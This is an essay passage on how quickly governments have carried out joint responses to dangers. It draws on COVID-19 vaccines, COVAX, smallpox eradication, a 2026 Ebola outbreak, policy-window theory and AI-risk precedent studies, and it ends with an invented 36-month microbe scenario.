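Treaties can stop people from doing something dangerous, but governments need a countermeasure such as a vaccine to stop a virus that is already spreading. Even the ozone agreement depended on a remedy, since countries gave up CFCs only as companies learned to make substitutes.

Inventing a vaccine and starting to produce it is close to a best-shot task, in which one successful effort is enough. Distribution depends on every country, which must each obtain doses, transport them and persuade people to accept them. Each dose can go to only one person, so while doses are scarce, countries that all wanted the vaccine invented compete to buy it.

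### From genome to vaccine in 326 days

Before COVID-19, the fastest vaccine on record was the one against mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | The American company Moderna and US government scientists settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it, in Seattle | 65 |
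| 27 July | Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, begin large efficacy trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine is more than 90% effective | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December | Britain begins vaccinating the public | 332 |
| 24 February 2021 | The first shipment from COVAX, the international sharing scheme, reaches Ghana | 410 |
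| 31 December 2021 | About 58% of the world's people, but under 10% in low-income countries, have had at least one dose | 720 |

Russia and China had started using their own vaccines some months before Britain, without waiting for results from large trials.

Developing a COVID-19 vaccine took less than a year, or under a fifth of a five-year window. Vaccinating just over half of humanity took another 13 months, even with factories running at full speed for most of that time.

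### What saved the time

Much of the research was already done. Work on SARS and MERS, a related disease that appeared in 2012, had shown that a coronavirus vaccine should train the immune system to recognise the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. In 2017 a team that included US government scientists published a way to hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna and Pfizer both used this design in their COVID-19 vaccines.

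Their vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells briefly use to make the spike. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it provoked much less inflammation. A manufacturer can target a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the production process the same. The 326 days were therefore only the last part of about two decades of work, and a vaccine against a virus from a family that nobody had studied would have taken longer.

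The trial phases also overlapped. Phase 1 of a vaccine trial tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests doses and immune responses in hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in tens of thousands. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next. In 2020 they started later phases based on early results, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived.

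A phase 3 trial can end once enough participants have fallen ill. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, half received the vaccine and half a placebo. The final analysis counted 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. How long a trial takes depends on how fast the disease is spreading. If 0.4% of 20,000 people on placebo fall ill each month, the trial reaches 160 cases in two months, but at 0.04% it takes 20 months. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because the disease was spreading so fast. Researchers can't test a remedy this way against a danger that has not arrived, so governments would have to rely on animal studies and other indirect evidence.

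The last saving came from building factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A company has little reason to take this risk by itself. Suppose a vaccine has a 25% chance of success and early production costs $500 million. The company has a 75% chance of losing the whole sum, and even if the vaccine works, it may only make the same sales a few months sooner. But if having the vaccine six months earlier would spare the public $50 billion in losses, the expected benefit is 0.25 × $50 billion = $12.5 billion, or 25 times the cost. A government can therefore gain by paying for the factory or promising to buy the doses, so that taxpayers bear the risk.

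### Operation Warp Speed

The United States did this on the largest scale. Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, began with about $10 billion and had about $18 billion by the end of the year. Its managers backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But all six targeted the virus's spike protein, so their chances were not independent, and they could have failed together if the spike had been a poor target.

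Moderna received almost $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses. It had never brought a product to market and could hardly have paid for a trial of 30,000 people and new production lines by itself. Pfizer declined development money but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if it delivered an authorised vaccine. Its success suggests that a large company may need only a guaranteed buyer, though its partner BioNTech also had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government.

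American regulators authorised two of the six vaccines in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July 2022. The other two never received US authorisation. The programme's original goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but according to the US Government Accountability Office, companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million received a first dose. They had planned the development and production of vaccines in detail but left the work of vaccinating people largely to the states, which got most of their money for it after Congress acted in late December.

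Operation Warp Speed was still very good value. American output was about $21 trillion a year, so losing 1% of it costs roughly $17.5 billion a month. The programme would have paid for itself by ending such a loss about a month earlier, even without counting the lives it saved.

### How COVAX was supposed to work

In 2020 the World Health Organization set up COVAX to pool the world's orders for COVID-19 vaccines. Its partners were Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Under the plan, richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would cover 92 poorer countries. Every member would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people, starting with health workers and those most at risk. After that, COVAX would give priority to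 the countries in greatest need.

The organisers offered the pool to rich countries as insurance. With the same 30% chance for each vaccine, a country that orders two has a 51% chance of getting at least one that works, while a pool of ten has a 97% chance. But a rich country could order six by itself, which gave it an 88% chance, and receive its doses first. The insurance was worth most to countries that could not afford it. Many rich governments gave COVAX money but also signed their own contracts, which took up most of the early supply. Anthony So and Joshua Woo (2020) found in *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries with 14% of the world's people.

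COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. It eventually delivered nearly two billion, according to Ehigiator (2026) in *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness, Seeks $2.5bn Investment*, but that took until the scheme closed at the end of 2023.

A shortage of money was one reason for the delay. COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020, far less than the United States was spending on its own programme. Export controls then cut off much of what COVAX had ordered. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. The European Union required export permits from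 January 2021, and Italy used the rule to block a shipment to Australia. American contracts and emergency powers kept almost all doses made in the United States at home until spring.

Donations filled part of the gap, but many came late and close to their expiry dates. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021, mainly because they were close to expiring. By then, production was no longer the main constraint. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses that year, enough to give two each to roughly 70% of humanity.

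### What wider sharing would have achieved

Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. They also estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths if every country had vaccinated at least 20% of its people, as COVAX intended, and about 600,000 more if every country had reached WHO's later target of 40%.

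In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Sam Moore and colleagues modelled a more radical change, in which countries shared all doses according to need from the start. They estimated that this would have saved about 1.3 million lives by the end of 2021. These estimates depend on uncertain death counts and assume that health services could have used the extra doses. Even so, unequal distribution probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. The vaccines saved many millions of lives, so developing them quickly did far more good than perfect sharing would have added.

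### Why governments served their own people first

Governments that kept doses at home have a reasonable defence. Voters had elected them to protect the country, and taxpayers had put up money for vaccines that might have failed. Without that money, everybody would have had fewer doses and waited longer. Many rich countries also had old populations and full hospitals in the winter of 2020–21, so a dose given there often saved more lives than one given in a younger country with few infections.

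In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues accepted part of this defence, arguing that a government may put its residents first until deaths fall to about the level of a bad flu season, then should release doses to countries still in crisis. This limit seems sensible. Andrew Levin and colleagues (2020) estimated that COVID-19 killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds and 1.4% of infected 65-year-olds. If both groups are equally likely to catch the virus and the vaccine works equally well for them, a dose saves about 140 times as many lives among the 65-year-olds. The defence was strong while rich countries were vaccinating their elderly, but much weaker once they were offering doses to healthy young adults while nurses elsewhere had none.

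A plan for a new danger should assume that governments will behave this way again, whether or not it is ethical. Extra production capacity shortens the wait without requiring any government to give up its place in line. If the world needs 10 billion doses and factories make a billion a month, the last country waits ten months, but doubling capacity would cut the wait to five.

### Smallpox in ten years

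Unlike the response to COVID-19, the campaign against smallpox began with an existing vaccine. The vaccine dated from 1796, but smallpox still killed about two million people a year in 1967.

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox. WHO adopted the goal the next year but gave it little money. It started an intensified programme only in January 1967, under the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived hot climates. The United States supplied money, staff and more vaccine, and an American company let WHO use its new forked needle, which made each vial enough for about four times as many people.

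The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on eradicating smallpox because neither gave up any advantage over the other. The Soviet Union was even developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years. The programme was also cheap, costing about $300 million, roughly two-thirds of which came from the countries that still had the disease. The United States alone was spending about $150 million a year on vaccinating its own people and keeping smallpox out, so two years of savings would have covered the whole programme. It therefore had reason to pay for everything itself, though it still needed every other country to let the vaccinators in.

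The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. If one patient infects five others in an unprotected population, vaccination has to protect more than 1 − 1/5, or 80%, before the disease dies out. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that. He used missionaries' radios to find villages with cases and vaccinated the people around each patient. Transmission there stopped within months, although fewer than half of the region's people had been vaccinated.

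This method, called surveillance and containment, relies on the same arithmetic but needs far fewer doses. If a team protects 85% of the people whom each patient would have infected, each patient infects an average of 0.75 people instead of five, and the outbreak shrinks even if nobody else in the country has been vaccinated. The method worked against smallpox because the disease causes an unmistakable rash, rarely spreads before the patient is visibly ill, and has no animal host. The vaccine also protects people who receive it within a few days of exposure. The method could not have stopped COVID-19, because people often pass on the virus before they feel ill.

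Smallpox was spreading in 31 countries when the intensified eradication programme began. By early 1974 it survived in only five, but India had one of its worst epidemics in decades that year, with about 188,000 reported cases. Health workers there searched more than 100 million households for patients. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who developed a rash in October 1977.

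The smallpox programme took almost eleven years, which was fast enough because it had no deadline. Each country that got rid of the disease saved lives at once, and a delay in Ethiopia did not cancel the gains in Brazil. With a seven-year window, the programme would have protected most countries but failed to remove the danger. Even that pace depended on a proven vaccine, a disease that anyone could recognise, and cooperation between two superpowers.

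### A target of 100 days

In 2021, the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Modellers estimate that vaccines on this schedule would have saved more than eight million lives during COVID-19, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*.

For COVID-19, the first injection came on day 65, the large trials began 133 days later, and authorisation took another 128 days. Meeting the 100-day target therefore requires doing most of the work before an outbreak. CEPI wants to study most of the virus families that could cause a pandemic and test vaccine technologies in advance, so that developers only have to insert the new virus's genetic sequence. Regulators could then judge much of the safety evidence beforehand. But researchers would still need time to learn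 whether the vaccine prevents disease, so officials would probably offer a 100-day vaccine to people at high risk before there was full proof that it works.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the 100 Days Mission, reported in January 2026 that the mission's target is not yet achievable in many areas, according to ANRS's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission*. The causes it gave include large budget cuts in 2025 and dependence on a few funders, according to Health Policy Watch's *geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*.

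The United States made some of the largest cuts, including all its funding for Gavi. In 2025 it cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and CEPI replaced only $54.3 million of it, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). That August, the US health department began winding down 22 other mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 greatly reduced the risk of dying, though he is right that they did not stop people from catching later variants. mRNA is also one of the fastest technologies to adapt, which matters with only a few years or months to act.

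Distribution may have slowed since COVID-19. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group of experts, found that vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries during COVID-19 and 24 to 27 months during recent mpox outbreaks, even though a suitable vaccine existed before those outbreaks began. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports that development aid for health has fallen back to its 2009 level.

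CEPI wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and already has $1.1 billion. It cites research estimating average losses from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year, so the plan would break even if it reduced them by about 0.1%. CEPI has an interest in a high estimate, but even if the true figure is a tenth as large, a reduction of about 1% would be enough. In September 2026, Norway and Britain pledged up to $240 million between them, about a tenth of the shortfall (CEPI, 2026).

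### The Ebola vaccine that nobody had paid for

In 2026 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested how fast these arrangements work. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May, after the disease had probably been spreading for weeks. Scientists had identified the virus that caused it, Bundibugyo, in 2007, but no country had licensed a vaccine against it. Doctors did have an effective vaccine, Ervebo, against the more common Zaire virus.

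Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* attributes the lack of a vaccine against Bundibugyo, a species of Ebola virus, to money rather than science. The virus had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so a company could not expect enough buyers to recover its costs. A task that only one actor needs to complete can thus go undone for 19 years if no actor would gain enough from doing it. In early June, CEPI announced more than $60 million to develop vaccines, and Gavi set aside up to $40 million to encourage manufacturers to prepare for production.

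By late July, researchers at the University of Oxford had begun the first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*. Making doses before trials had shown that a vaccine worked was exceptional in 2020, but it had since become part of the plan.

| Step | COVID-19, days after the genome | Bundibugyo, days after Congo declared the outbreak |
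|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a vaccine designed for the virus | 65 | about 70 |
| First efficacy trial of such a vaccine | 198 | 199 |
| First authorisation after an efficacy trial | 326 | none by 1 December 2026 (day 200) |

Developers were therefore no faster against a virus that scientists had known about for 19 years than they had been against a new one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had far less money in 2026 and the efficacy trial took place in a region where armed groups were fighting and people had attacked health workers. But a lack of doses did not delay the trial, because doses existed at least four months before the first participant received one. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) dates that first injection to 30 November.

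The Ervebo vaccine might have helped sooner, since animal studies suggested it could offer some protection against Bundibugyo. Business Today's *Here’s how vaccine alliance Gavi committed to speed Ebola vaccine* puts the world's emergency stockpile at 500,000 doses. Congo did not request any until August. The stockpile's managers then released 70,000 within about a week, 20,000 for a trial and 50,000 for health workers. The first 16,000 or so arrived on 21 August, 98 days after the declaration. By then the virus had killed 2,557 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congo receives more than 16,000 doses of Ebola vaccine* (2026).

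The trial, called Tumaini, opened another two months later, on 23 October. It uses a version of the smallpox method and enrols people who had contact with a patient in the previous 21 days. Researchers randomly assign them to receive a vaccine immediately or on day 29, so they can compare the groups without denying anyone a dose, according to ABC News' *1st person inoculated in trial for Ebola vaccine* (2026). It was reasonable to wait for some laboratory evidence, since people who wrongly think they are protected may take more risks. But Ervebo was already licensed and in storage, so preparing the trial in May would have had little downside. If the trial had started earlier, researchers might have learned whether the vaccine worked before the outbreak grew much larger.

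By 1 December the outbreak had infected more than 12,000 people and killed more than 6,000, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). Researchers expect the first trial results in early 2027. Cullinan's *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* (2026) reports that Gavi has agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine if it proves effective and regulators approve it. Doctors Without Borders has asked for a price close to production cost.

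If the vaccine works, Congo should get it much faster than poor countries got COVID-19 vaccines, because the doses exist and few rich countries want them. If the virus were also spreading in Europe and North America, Gavi would have to compete with governments that can pay more. WHO's members are still negotiating the pathogen-sharing rules that would reserve part of the supply for poorer countries.

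## How to judge the chances in a new case

Past cases show how long each task in a joint response has taken, but no past danger will closely match the next one. Anyone estimating the chances in a new case has to decide which precedents resemble it and how far to rely on such a short record.

### Choosing the precedents

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies risks from advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled comparable problems. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wanted to know how they would deal with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that make a past case informative, and they would suit many other sudden dangers:

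1. The threat may arrive at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

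Climate change was a weak precedent, mainly because MIRI expected most of the harm to fall on people in poor countries rather than on the officials making the decisions. Solar storms that damage power grids were too small a danger to be a close comparison. Even the highest estimate of expected losses, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox was only a partial match, since the disease was ancient and doctors had done most of the preparation before the eradication campaign began.

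The 2008 financial crisis was the most informative case. Sinick, who relied mainly on one book about the crisis, found that senior officials had ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and that some risks were neglected because no agency was responsible for them. Almost everybody lost from the crash, including powerful people, yet nobody prevented it. He called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will cope with AI.

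One such case should change an estimate only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are generally careless about rare disasters. Careless governments would have had perhaps a 90% chance of missing the 2008 crisis, but careful ones might have had a 50% chance, because financial crises are hard to predict. The failure to foresee it then moves the odds of carelessness from 1:1 to 9:5, which raises the probability from 50% to 64%. A second failure by the same officials in the same decade would raise it less, because it would partly repeat the evidence from the first.

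MIRI looked at a few cases, most of them briefly, and said it could not draw confident conclusions. In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser's own answer to whether the world's leaders would manage AI well was "probably not".

None of the six criteria covers how long the response took, which is a serious gap if the window is short. MIRI also judged each event as a whole, even though governments failed to prevent the 2008 crisis and their central banks then produced one of the fastest joint responses on record. A better method is to look for a precedent for each task. Officials might miss a new danger as they missed the 2008 crisis, negotiate over it as they did over nuclear missiles, and develop a remedy as they did for COVID-19.

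### When a warning event leads to an agreement

Governments often act only after a shock. A comparison of four warning events suggests five conditions that help turn a shock into an international agreement.

| Condition | Three Mile Island (1979) | Chernobyl (1986) | Ozone hole (1985) | COVID-19 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Only after the Montreal conference | Disputed |
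| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments' political interests are aligned | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| A solution is available | Yes, within one country | Yes, in existing guidelines | Partly | Partly |
| Agreement | None | Two conventions within months | A protocol within about two years | A treaty that states still cannot sign |

A warning event that leads to no agreement can still make the next response faster. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. Other countries studied the accident but did not seek a treaty. American power companies set up their own inspection institute that December, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded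 with a non-binding action plan.

The five conditions are easier to apply to the past than to the future. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them, so many other lists would fit those cases equally well. "Aligned politics" also comes close to restating the result, since governments that sign an agreement must have wanted one. The list is most useful if somebody checks it before a shock and then works on the conditions that aren't met.

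*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) proposes a stricter set of tests. Among other things, the event has to come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people, and turn them against the activity that caused it. Its examples from computer security show that public attention does not follow technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House intervened.

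### Why policy windows close unused

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained in a 1984 book why it matters so much to have a solution ready. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), he argued that problems, solutions and politics develop separately, like three streams. He rejected the idea that politicians notice a problem, officials work out the options, and politicians then choose the best one. In his account, major change becomes possible only when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and those in power have the motive and opportunity to adopt it, all at the same time.

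Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It closes when attention moves elsewhere, perhaps years before it is too late to prevent the catastrophe. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists the usual reasons: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, an important person leaves office, or no single proposal wins out.

Most policy windows close before anyone can use them, because a serious proposal takes years to develop and attention rarely lasts that long. Experts have to revise the proposal until it is technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the public and to politicians. Kingdon therefore gave a large role to "policy entrepreneurs", who put time and influence into a favoured proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Politicians may stop paying attention to a problem unless they know that a solution exists.

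The 1986 nuclear conventions fit this account well, since the agency's guidelines were two years old when the reactor exploded, but the theory is flexible enough to fit almost any case. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges complaints that scholars apply the theory without rigour or consistent definitions. Of the 3,459 articles they found that cited it from 2014 to 2022, only 334 applied it.

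Kingdon was also writing about one government, but an international agreement needs several to be receptive at once. If each of four governments is receptive half the time, independently of the others, all four are receptive together only about 6% of the time. A shared shock may help mainly by making several governments receptive at the same time.

### The case for expecting failure

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

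1. Joint responses to comparable dangers have mostly taken longer than a few years.
2. The faster responses were cheap or narrow, or they drew on earlier preparation.
3. A new danger will offer none of these advantages.

If all three are true, the next response will probably come too late.

Governments have often responded slowly to past risks, but this may be because they weren't strongly motivated, not because they couldn't act faster. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took more than eight years, yet the final talks lasted ten days. Most governments in the slow cases had no deadline and many other matters to deal with. A pessimist can answer that unwillingness is part of the problem, and that even mortal danger doesn't always overcome it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear a nuclear arms race, but they still began one.

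The claim about fast responses can be criticized as hindsight. Every success has a past, so somebody can always say that people had prepared for it, and nearly any burden looks small next to a catastrophe. The US government spent billions on COVID-19 vaccines that might have failed, and the INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union station inspectors outside each other's missile factories. These commitments were neither small nor narrow by ordinary standards.

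To avoid this trap, one could count a response as prepared only if people already had a text, institution or technology they could use within weeks. The premise holds fairly well under this test. Vaccine developers already had the spike design, and the INF negotiators could build on talks that had begun more than five years before the final round. But then the argument is a good reason to prepare rather than to think that failure is certain.

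Some preparation works against dangers that nobody foresaw. The 2005 health regulations describe the consequences of a disease without naming it, and mRNA technology can target a virus that did not exist when scientists developed the technology. Such tools would help less against a danger unlike any before it.

In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for people who had managed a harder kind of foresight. They had to have started work against a severe, complex threat decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working. His best earlier example was Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Korzekwa scored 20 further leads out of 10 and found no clear example, though he thought six deserved a closer look, including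 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and work on encryption that could resist quantum computers.

He spent about half an hour on each case, and the quality of the research suffered. Among the new cases, efforts against antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11 compared with Szilárd's 7.24. Alexander Fleming had warned about resistance in 1945. AI Impacts says his warning came more than 20 years before the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors had already reported resistant staphylococci in the 1940s.

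The search also applied a stricter standard than a real response would have to meet. Governments can take advice from scientists and learn from smaller versions of a danger, as most of the people in Korzekwa's cases did. Swiss planners preparing their mountain fortresses, for example, could watch how other countries' armies fought. His results suggest that people seldom prepare well without such feedback. This is worrying mainly for a danger whose first serious instance would leave no chance to prepare for another.

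Pessimists add that even a disaster may not persuade governments to prepare for the next one. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses COVID-19 as its main example. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) points to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few laboratories do this research, so a ban would have caused fairly little disruption, and nobody has ruled out that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yet in August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

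One reader of Soares's essay replied that governments have done harder things, such as keeping the number of nuclear powers low and destroying most chemical weapons under inspection. Another objected that both superpowers had their own strong reasons to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Both readers are right. The examples are evidence that governments can restrain a dangerous technology, but neither effort was quick, so they aren't evidence that governments can do it in three years.

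### The case for expecting success

The optimistic argument also has three premises:

1. Effort rises as a danger becomes visible.
2. Forecasts of failure usually hold effort fixed, so they are too gloomy.
3. Rich states can redirect very large resources once they decide to.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI disasters, where the public and governments do little until it is too late. He expected rules to grow stricter as the danger became plainer, because people think ahead and often listen to experts.

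This argument is weakest for dangers that people get used to. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that when harm grows gradually, each incident looks much like the last and nobody feels that a line has been crossed. People may also put their effort into the wrong thing. *If Anyone Builds It* says that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Barnett shares part of this worry and gives the example of a 1998 American copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even for purposes that didn't infringe copyright, and that may have discouraged research on encryption.

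The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave the second premise its name in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to expect people to walk into a disaster that they would in fact act to avoid. Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's prediction that ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, and fears about the year-2000 computer bug. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because people often phrase warnings ("this will happen unless we act") as forecasts.

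A forecast that changes behaviour may have no correct value. Suppose governments will start a large programme only if experts put the chance of disaster above 50%, and the programme would cut that chance from 80% to 20%. If the experts announce 80%, governments will act and the chance will fall to 20%, but if they announce 20%, governments won't act and it will stay at 80%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts instead. In this example, the experts could truthfully say "80% without the programme and 20% with it", which is also more useful to a minister.

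Examples of disasters avoided do not prove that forecasts are too gloomy on average. Readers answered Schubert with the outbreak of the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, and with the 2008 crisis. He replied that he was describing a general tendency and accepted that people sometimes do sleepwalk. He later added five circumstances that make it more likely:

- The catastrophe comes too fast for people to react.
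- They cannot easily tell whether it will happen.
- They can see it, but other concerns feel more urgent.
- Conflict or free riding gets in the way.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

A sudden danger that requires rivals to hold back meets at least the condition about conflict, and probably the one about speed. The correction for sleepwalk bias should therefore be small in such a case, even if it is large for dangers in general.

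As for resources, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. By 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled from its pre-launch level. Money can speed up research and build factories, but it can't easily win a rival's trust. The United States spent the Sputnik money to outdo the Soviet Union, and a frightened government may again try to outdo its rival when safety requires both sides to slow down.

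Most of the evidence supports the optimists when one rich state can solve the problem by spending money, and the pessimists when rivals have to give something up.

### A short and skewed record

Historians mostly write about agreements that exist, so the record leaves out failed attempts. If governments start 100 negotiations, of which 40 succeed within three years, 20 succeed later and 40 never do, a list of signed treaties has 60 entries. Someone using that list would estimate the chance of success within three years at two-thirds, when it was actually 40%.

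Other omissions make the record look worse than it was. After programmers fixed the year-2000 bug, many people concluded there had never been a danger, and few scholars study disasters that did not happen. One reader of Schubert proposed collecting a representative sample of old warnings and checking how each turned out, but admitted this would be hard. No sample could include a danger that killed everyone, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence than it looks.

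The sample is also very small. Of the five arms agreements timed earlier, only New START took less than five years. That is 20%, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 66%, and even that range assumes a random sample, which this was not. Precedents like these are a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of success, but we can't use them to distinguish a 10% chance from a 50% one.

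### A danger with 36 months to act

An invented case shows how to use the record anyway. Four rival powers are developing an engineered microbe that extracts metal from ore. A laboratory finds that it could spread from mines to farmland and destroy staple crops everywhere, and experts think another 36 months of use would make the spread unstoppable. The powers must stop using the microbe under a treaty they can verify. Somebody must also develop an agent that kills any microbes that have already escaped, and most countries must apply it.

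The table lists the fastest and slowest durations from the historical cases. Its figures for talks and entry into force come only from arms agreements, because the treaty has to restrain rivals. The time for talks includes settling who must take part. The last column shows how long each task could take if all the others went at record speed and work on the remedy did not wait for the treaty.

| Task | Fastest, in months | Slowest, in months | Limit, in months |
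|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 (COVID-19) | 24 (ozone, 1974 to 1976) | 12 |
| Talks | 12 (New START) | 99 (Partial Test Ban Treaty) | 33 |
| Entry into force | 2 (Partial Test Ban Treaty) | 35 (Biological Weapons Convention) | 23 |
| Carrying out the restraint | 0 (Partial Test Ban Treaty) | 36 (INF Treaty) | 21 |
| Developing the remedy | 11 (COVID-19 vaccine) | 198 (CFC substitutes) | 22 |
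| Distributing it | 13 (COVID-19 vaccine, to 58% of people) | 129 (smallpox eradication) | 24 |
| Total, one after another | 39 | 521 | |

If each task waits for the one before, the response takes 39 months even at record speed, and comes three months late. Such waiting could easily happen, since a government may refuse to pay for a remedy while its rivals are still spreading the microbe. If work on the remedy starts as soon as governments recognise the danger, the restraint is in place by month 15 and the remedy has reached most people by month 25. At the slowest recorded speeds, the whole sequence would take more than 43 years.

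Nobody should count on six records in a row, and the plan is most likely to fail at the talks. New START took 12 months, but its negotiators started with an inherited text and familiar inspection methods. Of the other four arms agreements, only the Biological Weapons Convention was signed within the 33-month limit, and it has no means of checking compliance. The INF talks took 73 months, but only the last nine or so came after Gorbachev's concession. Drafting a verified deal therefore takes about a year or less when both sides want one, and most of the remaining delay comes from waiting until they do. If drafting takes nine months, the four powers would have to want a deal within 24 months of the alarm.

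The plan could also fail because the remedy takes too long to develop. Twenty-two months is enough if scientists already understand the problem as well as they understood coronaviruses in 2020, but the mumps vaccine took about four years.

An early pause would give developers more time. If the powers stop using the microbe in month 15 and its spread slows by half, the remaining 21 months become 42. The remedy then has to be in use by month 57, and developers have 43 months instead of 22. For this reason alone, it may be worth starting a pause at signature, before inspectors arrive, although the collapse of the informal test pause in 1961 shows that relying on one for long is risky.

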